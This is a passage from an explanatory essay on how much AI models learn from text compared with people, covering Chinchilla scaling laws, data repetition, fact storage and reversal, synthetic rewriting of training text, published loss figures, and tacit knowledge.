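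Training can be slow even with enough chips, because the chips have to exchange information. Byrnes cites a 2015 comparison by the group AI Impacts, which suggested that the best supercomputers of the time could not quite move data fast enough to simulate a brain in real time. Taken at face value, that would mean decades of training. But most connections in the brain are short, so most of the simulated ones would stay within one chip. Byrnes very roughly estimated that this would cut the traffic between chips by a factor of 1,000. He also cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used 10^23 operations in 14 days. Ten times as many operations, enough for 30 years of learning, would take 140 days at the same rate.

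In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the next kind of AI would go from random parameters to the level of an adult human in "maybe a couple weeks". He assumes that it would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person, thanks to faster hardware, parallel learning and less wasted time, and that researchers would use something like ten high-end chips. Learning 100 times as fast would turn 20 years into about ten weeks, so getting there in two weeks would require learning about 500 times as fast.

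Computing power is also a constraint. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of Cotra's figure, is more than enough to match a brain. Twenty years at that rate is about 6 × 10^22 operations. Ten chips as fast as Meta's would perform only about 5 × 10^21 in two weeks, so the algorithm would have to use about 13 times fewer operations than his upper limit. Byrnes expects large savings of this kind, but he can't demonstrate them without the algorithm.

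There is some evidence that brains learn very differently from language models. Byrnes notes that an engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing to age 20 as in a year of work. He cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI is several hundred million. He says he has no great explanation for the difference. How much people and models learn from each page is a separate question.

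Even if Byrnes is right, his machine wouldn't have read everything by the end of those two weeks. He expects it to know a lot about many subjects and to study others when it needs them. If it read 500 times as fast as a person and never stopped, it would take about 55 years to read the Library of Congress, unless many copies divided up the books and pooled what they learned. But it could read a thousand books on one subject in about twelve and a half hours.

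## How much text produces how much capability

A language model improves as it trains on more text, but each further gain takes much more text than the last. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, will fall, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities the model will gain as a result.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

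L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since nobody can always guess an author's next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the third is the extra loss from training it on too little text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

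The results suggested that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of computation, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.5 percent right and Gopher got 60 percent. Chinchilla also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*.

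Some of the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The published constants imply that DeepMind should have used Chinchilla's computation to train a model with about 32 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepMind chose.

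With b at 0.28, training on ten times as much text multiplies the last term of the formula by 10^−0.28, or 0.52, which roughly halves the loss due to limited text. With the corrected b, it cuts that loss to 43 percent of its original value. The next table uses the corrected constants to show how more text would affect a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Training tokens | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Perplexity |
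|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.90 | 6.7 |

Perplexity, e^L, is another way to express the loss L. A perplexity of 7.2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Going from 14 trillion to 140 trillion tokens would use up most of the good text on the public web and lower the loss by only about 0.02.

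### How far size can replace text

A developer with as many chips as it wants but little text could build a larger model, which gets more out of each page. The formula gives a limit to how much this can help.

Start from a compute-optimal model, one for which no other split of the same computation between parameters and text would give a lower loss. Since computation is about 6ND, the developer could make the model 1 percent larger by cutting the text by 1 percent. That would reduce the size term, A/N^a, by about a percent of itself (0.34 percent, say) and raise the text term, B/D^b, by about b percent of itself. If the split is already the best one, the two changes must cancel:

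a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the text term, and together they add up to (1 + b/a) times the text term.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, and the text term can grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss is back where it started. Because the text term is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer can reduce the text by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

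With the published exponents this is (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. With the corrected ones it is about 7.1.

So even an infinitely large model trained this way would need at least about an eighth of the text to do equally well. For Chinchilla, that is about 190 billion tokens, which would still take a person more than 3,000 years to read.

The limit is looser for models that are small for the amount they have read, because their size holds them back. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 165 times less text. Many models are now like this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models train on up to 100 times more text than is optimal by Chinchilla's standard, because a smaller model is cheaper to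 run.

The derivation also assumes that the model goes through its text once and learns as DeepMind's models did. A better learning algorithm would have different constants, and the formula doesn't predict how good they could get.

### What a model learns at each amount

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of one language model trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the original, trained on about 30 billion. The paper tested whether each version could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, what its internal states encoded about sentence structure and meaning, what facts it had learned, and how well it did at tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

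The models learned most of the grammar and basic features of meaning from 10 million to 100 million words. They needed far more text to learn commonsense knowledge and the skills for the practical tasks, and those scores were still rising at billions of words. The researchers concluded that understanding a text requires knowing the language, but that something else accounted for most of the recent progress.

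Frequency probably explains much of this. A hundred million words is about five million sentences. A grammatical pattern found in one sentence out of a hundred will appear about 50,000 times, while a fact found in one out of ten million may not appear at all.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, teams train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the harder version. *GPT or BERT: why not both?* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) describes GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. In one of the competition's tests, the model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". In another, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, it has to pick which of two situations makes a statement more plausible. Guessing would score 50 percent on both.

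| Training text | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 81% | 55% |
| 100 million words | 86% | 58% |

So a model can be quite good at grammar and still do hardly better than chance on questions about the world. These models are small, and larger ones might learn somewhat more from the same words, but the gap between grammar and world knowledge is very wide.

Beyond some point, more reading may stop adding knowledge. Understanding AI compares a model to a physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more wouldn't give the student a superhuman grasp of physics, because the extra books mostly repeat the first 20. For this reason, the 2023 essay predicts that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks.

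The argument works for textbooks. It is weaker for the whole written record, because many things appear in only a few documents and no student has read the literature of every field. Ability also need not stop growing when reading stops adding knowledge, since models improve by other means too, and some have since proved theorems that no mathematician had.

### Why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities

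A small difference in loss can matter a lot. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 2 percent, and Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher on the exam questions.

A model can improve greatly at one skill while its loss barely changes, partly because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with that skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. Learning arithmetic might reduce a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.003. If the model were forgetting some rare poems at the same time, the average might not fall at all.

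Small improvements on each step of a long task can greatly increase how often a model finishes it. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about 0.5 percent of its attempts. At 99 percent per step it finishes 61 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 95 percent. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see the ability appear suddenly, although the model had been getting steadily better at the steps.

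Researchers had reported abilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When GPT-3 models got partial credit for nearly correct sums, their improvement with size looked gradual.

That makes sudden abilities less mysterious, but they matter just as much. A plan with 50 steps either works or doesn't, and people who want to know whether a system is dangerous care whether the whole plan works. To predict that a system will become able to complete the plan, they would have to measure how well it does the individual steps, which requires knowing the steps in advance.

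Loss can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and some wrong token 0.5. Its first guess is never right, but its average loss is only 0.8. Another model gives the correct token 0.9 on four questions out of five and 0.001 on the fifth. Its first guess is right 80 percent of the time, but its average loss is almost 1.5, because loss rises steeply as the probability of the correct token approaches zero.

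The result also depends on the text used for the measurement. *Paloma* (2023) tested models on many separate kinds of writing and code. Three models trained only on general web pages did badly on some of the other sources, and sometimes their predictions there got worse as they trained on more text. A formula fitted to one kind of text may therefore be of little use for judging what a model is learning about another.

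### Reading the same text again

Developers who run short of new text can train on the old text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 experiments to find out what that is worth. They found that up to four passes through a text are nearly as good as the same quantity of new text, and that the value of each further pass then falls away. Their formula for the effective amount of text is

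D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15.4 that sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many times the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The last row is optimistic, since a model trained on the same pages too many times starts to memorize them and gets worse at predicting other text. Repetition also helps explain some of the BabyLM results. In 2024, teams that used more computation tended to do better, often by training on their small dataset many times. For 2025, the organizers limited everyone to ten passes.

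In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. The usual approach of using larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the predictions worse. They fixed this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than normal, which discourages memorizing. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, since separately trained models make partly different mistakes.

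Researchers estimated, by extrapolating to unlimited computation, that their best training method needed about a fifth as much text as their baseline to reach the same loss. A smaller model trained to imitate the averaged predictions of several models kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. The experiments were tiny by current standards, but the researchers expected the saving to persist with more text. If it does, computation can replace much of the missing text, but these results don't suggest that it could replace nearly all of it.

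Which text a model reads also matters a lot. Patel and Han took the best public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text improved scores as much as 12 times the computation would have, while better models and training methods improved them as much as 3.7 times the computation would have. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could have either one without the other.

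Better text here means more text and better filtering. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select useful pages. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, but strict filtering for a large model leaves too little text, so the developer has to repeat the remaining pages dozens of times. They cite evidence from 2026 that such repetition works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

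### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies rarely publish the loss of their strongest models, but in November 2026 OpenAI did so for 13 of them, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what makes modern AI intelligent comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. The equivalence comes from information theory. If a model assigns probability p to a token, a program can store that token in about −log2 p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, while four letters of English, about one token, ordinarily take 32 bits to store.

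METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures. Its paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

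This is surprising given the Chinchilla formula, which predicts that each equal step down in loss should take more computing power than the last. But the formula assumes that the training method stays the same, and OpenAI's probably didn't. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then two years of ordinary research produced results all at once, and the company could apply them using the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the recent rate reflects catching up and may not last.

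A further problem is that OpenAI used text from its own codebase for the measurement. OpenAI kept this code out of training, and no model can have memorized it from the web. But a model could get better at predicting the code because its developers trained it on more code, without knowing any more history or medicine. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the dull details that may still produce gains.

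Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. OpenAI also admits that it used little test text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artifact, though the blog's author thinks that is unlikely.

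According to the same post, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable over those almost three years. Most of that progress must have come from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

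Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly, and notes that the levels of the two companies' losses aren't comparable because the figures come from different texts.

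In 2026 the mismatch is reversed, with the loss of OpenAI's models dropping while two broad indexes of capability show no sudden change. METR researchers have suggested that capability also depends on how well a model uses a long answer, for instance by working through a problem in writing before it replies, and that OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their capability came from this and how much from prediction. This is still only a hypothesis, but o3 and the 2026 models together show that changes in loss don't reliably predict changes in capability, or vice versa, at least over a year or two.

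None of these figures shows how much text the models were trained on. Loss can fall because of more text, better text, more parameters or a better algorithm, and OpenAI hasn't separated their effects.

### Taking a subject out of the training text

Another way to find out what a particular body of text contributes is to remove it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, but they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

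A filter would probably do less to keep a model from learning a subject such as hacking than to keep it from learning specialized biology. Hacking relies heavily on programming and on knowing how networks and operating systems work, so a model that reads about these learns most of what it needs. A developer couldn't remove all that text without ruining the model as a programmer. Much specialized biology, by contrast, consists of experimental findings that nobody could deduce from general principles, so a model that hasn't read them doesn't know them.

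The results would also depend on the kind of test. O'Brien's team mainly asked questions that test knowledge. A model allowed to try something during the test, see what happens and try again could find out some of what it had never read. A stronger model might also fill more of the gaps by reasoning, so results from models of 6.9 billion parameters may not carry over to much larger ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to train the removed knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. But when the researchers put relevant information in the models' context, as a search tool might, the models could use it right away.

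## How much a model learns from each page, compared with a person

A language model can use a page in its context right away. Training on the page is less reliable, and afterward the model may be able to recite the page but not answer a simple question about it.

### One fact, from page to answer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models* so that they could control everything a model read about them. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Each person had a six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. The researchers trained small models on all the biographies, and then on questions and answers about half of the people so that the models would learn how to answer. Then they asked the models the same questions about the other half.

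The models could complete the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. One model still failed after training on every person's biography 1,350 times.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped a model partway through a biography and trained a simple classifier to predict the person's employer from the model's internal state. The classifier did little better than guessing just after Anya's name, but was nearly always right just before the word "Meta". The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography, including the birth date, city and university, and a question that gives only the name leaves most of that out. Birth dates came straight after the name, and the models answered a third of the questions about them correctly.

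Training on five biographies of each person, with different wording and the sentences in different orders, raised the score from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Different wording alone raised it to 41 percent, and five reorderings of the same sentences raised it to 70 percent. If Anya works at Meta and the words before "Meta" keep changing, her name is the only clue that always works, so training ties the employer to her name.

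Giving the model several varied biographies of some people also improved its answers about people who had only one biography. This may partly explain why models trained on the web, where thousands of pages describe the same celebrities, do better than the basic experiment suggests.

### How much fits in a model

In a later paper in the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts of this kind a model can store. They counted in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same sort of biographies, calculates the size of one person's entry without the name:

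log2(67,200 birth dates × 200 birth cities × 300 universities × 100 subjects × 263 employers × 2 pronouns) ≈ 47.6 bits

(The city where someone works follows from the employer, so it adds nothing.)

When the models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, they stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Anya's entry therefore takes up about 24 parameters after 1,000 exposures and about 48 after 100.

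At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than enough to store all the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together contain about 20.5 billion words, so those facts take up at most 0.7 bits per word. If the books in the Library of Congress hold no more factual information per word, their 4.7 trillion tokens contain at most 2.4 trillion bits, which a model with 1.2 trillion parameters could store. Some current models are probably larger.

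So Bostrom's machine would probably have room for the library's facts, but learning them would be harder. Few facts in a library appear 1,000 times, and junk text interferes with learning. When models read seven junk tokens for every useful one and saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. Marking the useful text, for example by putting the name of a good website in front of it, raised this to half. With 1,000 exposures, the junk did much less harm.

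All these figures are for facts that fit a template. It is less clear how to count the bits in a proof or a skill.

### Rare facts and reversed facts

The number of exposures matters in real text too. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. The researchers also removed the relevant documents for some questions and trained another model from scratch. The new model did worse on those questions, so the documents probably made the difference. They extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

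Models also had trouble using a fact in the opposite direction from the one they had read. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

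Berglund's team trained GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each, all putting the name first. When given the rest of a fact and asked for the name, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. It could easily reverse a fact that was in its context.

Next-token prediction explains much of this. A sentence that gives Cruise's name and then his mother's trains the model to predict her name from his, but not the reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that even training on the whole internet wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are too rare to appear in both orders. They got much better results by also training on text with the words reversed. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained with some similar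 methods store the two directions as separate entries, rather than as one fact that works both ways.

Newer models store most facts, at least those in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply what came next when given the article up to the point where the fact appears. To count as knowing the fact, it also had to answer four questions, two of them reversed.

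GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed the questions on about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and on 11 or 12 percent when they reasoned. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent from the most-viewed fifth, but it could recall only 63 percent of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones. GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reversed questions than on direct ones, and reasoning cut the difference to 2 points.

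Neither model can have anywhere near a quadrillion parameters, so the 2022 estimate was far too pessimistic for facts like these. But developers value Wikipedia highly and often train on it several times. A fact that appears only once, in one out-of-print book, is harder for a model to learn.

### Studying a text instead of rereading it

If varied wording makes facts usable, a model could write the variations itself. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the original texts made it slightly worse at multiple-choice questions about them. Training it on paraphrases helped a little, but each further batch helped less.

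Their own method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in a text. GPT-4 then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that text. A text with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short article can produce a lot of new material. EntiGraph expanded the 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, which would take a person about eight years to read. Training on them raised the model's score from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Without this training, the model scored 60.4 percent when a search system supplied the original passages during the test, so training gave about 80 percent of the improvement that search did.

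Rewriting can't add facts that the source doesn't contain or imply. Yang and colleagues treat a text as a network of stated relations. If the text describes how A relates to B and how B relates to C, a model trained on it may learn both relations without learning how A relates to C. EntiGraph, their rewriting method, writes out that third relation. Once it has written out everything that follows from the text, further rewriting adds nothing for the model to learn.

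GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, which leaves open whether a model could teach itself this way. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that one could. The model looked at a document, proposed ways to study it (such as building a timeline, inventing a quiz or linking new facts to familiar ones) and carried out each one. It then trained on the text it had written. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on questions that require finding a fact in a company's financial reports.

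| What the model had to work with | Wikipedia questions | Financial facts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% | 4% |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Training on paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Training on Active Reading text | 63% | 66% |
| No extra training, but the right document in context | 66% | 85% |

Material that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote for itself worked slightly better than material from a 70-billion-parameter model. On the full set of financial questions, some of which also require reasoning, Active Reading scored only 27 percent, compared with 44 percent when the documents were in context.

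The method needs a huge amount of text. The articles in this test made up about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia, and the model generated 4 billion words from them, nearly as many as English Wikipedia contains. Lin's team then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia and produced a trillion tokens, about 170 times the length of the original. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5 percent on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3 percent before. Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version scored 17.1 percent. The gain was large, but the new score was still well below the scores for the small set of articles. Recall of any one article fell as the number of articles grew, until the researchers changed the training settings and mixed in a lot of ordinary text.

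A related method works on a whole training collection. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers paired documents on similar subjects, trained a model to write one document in each pair from the other, and added the model's output to the training text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters got up to about 60 percent of the improvement they would have gotten from 20 times as much distinct text.

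### Two hundred million words

People seem to need far less text than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold.

The ratio of a million to one is right only near the top of the range of training set sizes. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's total, and Llama 3's 15 trillion is 75,000 times. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, more than four times the 45 trillion in Inkling's training set. Patel also treats words and tokens as the same, and correcting for that lowers each ratio by about a quarter.

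The extra text lets a language model know about far more subjects than any person does. A fairer test gives a model about as much language as a child gets. The 2024 BabyLM winner was trained that way, and it barely beat chance on simple questions about the world. So models do learn less than people when given a similar amount of language, and the dispute is about why.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between how much data people and deep learning systems need comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already has almost two decades of experience with moving objects, roads and other people. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed a simple platform game so that players could rely less on what they already knew. For example, they replaced keys, ladders and monsters with plain blocks,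 or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled the wrong way. When they hid the main clues about objects together, players took more than twenty minutes to finish, compared with under two for the original game, and many resorted to memorizing moves. Most of these changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning program tested on a smaller version, because it had started without any prior knowledge of objects.

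The experiment shows that people owe much of their speed to what they already know, but not how they learned it from so little. Even the confused players understood space, objects, and cause and effect.

Evolution could have supplied some of this knowledge, but Patel doubts that it supplied much, since the human genome takes up at most about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely provided a good way of learning. He also points out that a trained model has plenty of prior knowledge, yet AI companies still pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far less help.

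However, current models often learn quickly from what is in their context. They can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved over ten plays of a board game almost as much as people did, which no earlier model had managed. The gap between models and people seems widest when a model has to store what it learns in its parameters, as it must to remember a whole library.

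### The senses and the size of the brain

The post next argues that children take in much more than words. LeCun's estimate of visual data overstated how much the optic nerve carries, but even after correcting it, the post finds that a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a training set of 40 trillion tokens contains.

People who are blind from birth are the obvious test of how much sensory data matters to intelligence. Byrnes, replying to the post, says that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 percent. Yet blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*,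 an essay on the differences between brains and neural networks, says that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tasks, but that their general reasoning is often normal.

How much this proves depends partly on numbers that nobody has established. If Byrnes is right about vision, a blind child receives about a seventh as much information as the 40 trillion tokens contain, instead of 15 times as much, though he says he didn't double-check his percentages. But the post includes a guess that the other senses together add about as much as vision, which would mean that blindness removes only half of the total. Blind and deafblind children can also touch things, move around and get help from other people, none of which a text-only model can do.

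The intelligence of blind people is good evidence against the idea that people are intelligent because they see so much. It is weaker evidence against the idea that acting in the world teaches things that text does not, because blind people also act in the world, using their other senses.

Brain size could also matter, because larger networks learn more from the same text. The post estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as one parameter, this is 15 times the rumored size of Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. But by the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited size would cut the text a well-balanced model needs by at most about 8.5-fold, far less than 50,000-fold. If size is the main explanation, brains must also learn in a way the formula doesn't describe.

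Language models can memorize whole pages after a single pass, which almost nobody can do, but people are better at applying what they learn to new cases. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn from little data in large, unstable steps, which keeps them from memorizing and eventually forces them to find general rules. The proposal is still speculative, but someone could test it by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

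Byrnes finds the explanation based on size coherent but doesn't believe it. He thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. As evidence, he says that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The machine in this comparison has prior experience, as a person does, so the comparison avoids the post's main objection. The post's author replies that there is a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

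### What a better learner would get from the library

The Library of Congress contains about 3.5 trillion words, 17,000 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood. A seed AI that learned as much from each page as a person does would learn far more from it than today's models do, especially from books that cover something no other book does. Its content overhang, the knowledge it could still absorb quickly, would include knowledge from text that earlier models had trained on without learning much.

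Current methods can extract some of that knowledge, but slowly. If a model expanded the library as much as Lin's team expanded Wikipedia, it would have about 800 trillion tokens to train on. Training a model the size of the largest Llama 3 on them once would take Meta's 16,000 chips nearly ten years, not counting the time to generate the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would take the same chips about ten weeks, but at 2 bits per parameter it could store only 16 billion bits, less than a hundredth of what the library might hold.

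People who study the question disagree about whether AI that learns much more from each page is near. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects familiar methods, such as synthetic text, larger models and practice inside learned simulations, to close most of the gap with people. Most of these methods save data by using more computation, so the author doubts that anyone could train a human-level system with less than about 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics chip. Byrnes thinks one such chip would be enough once somebody finds the right algorithm. The post also discusses Yarrow Bouchard, who agrees with Byrnes that something fundamental is missing but concludes that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows what is missing.

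Patel points out that AI companies can make a lot of money without settling this. A model has to learn a skill only once, however inefficiently, and can then use it in billions of conversations. For work that models can't be trained for in advance, he says the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

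## What writing leaves out

However well a machine learns from text, it can only learn what the text contains or implies. People have never written down some of what they know, and several philosophers have argued that people could never write down everything they know.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put the idea in a phrase in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): we can know more than we can tell. You can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably can't explain how. Polanyi also discussed how cyclists stay upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and the turn has to be tight enough to balance the lean. For a bicycle leaning at angle θ and moving at speed v,

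curvature of the turn = g × tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the turn needs to be only a quarter as tight. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't help someone who can't ride.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had made a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing that well required a second rule, using the second rule well would require a third, and nobody could ever begin to act. So a book of rules is useful only to someone who can already do a good deal without rules.

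Neither argument shows that a reader can't pick up a skill from text. Language models learned to write grammatical sentences mostly from examples rather than grammar books. What a machine can learn by reading depends on which skills leave enough traces in writing, and that is partly an empirical question.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

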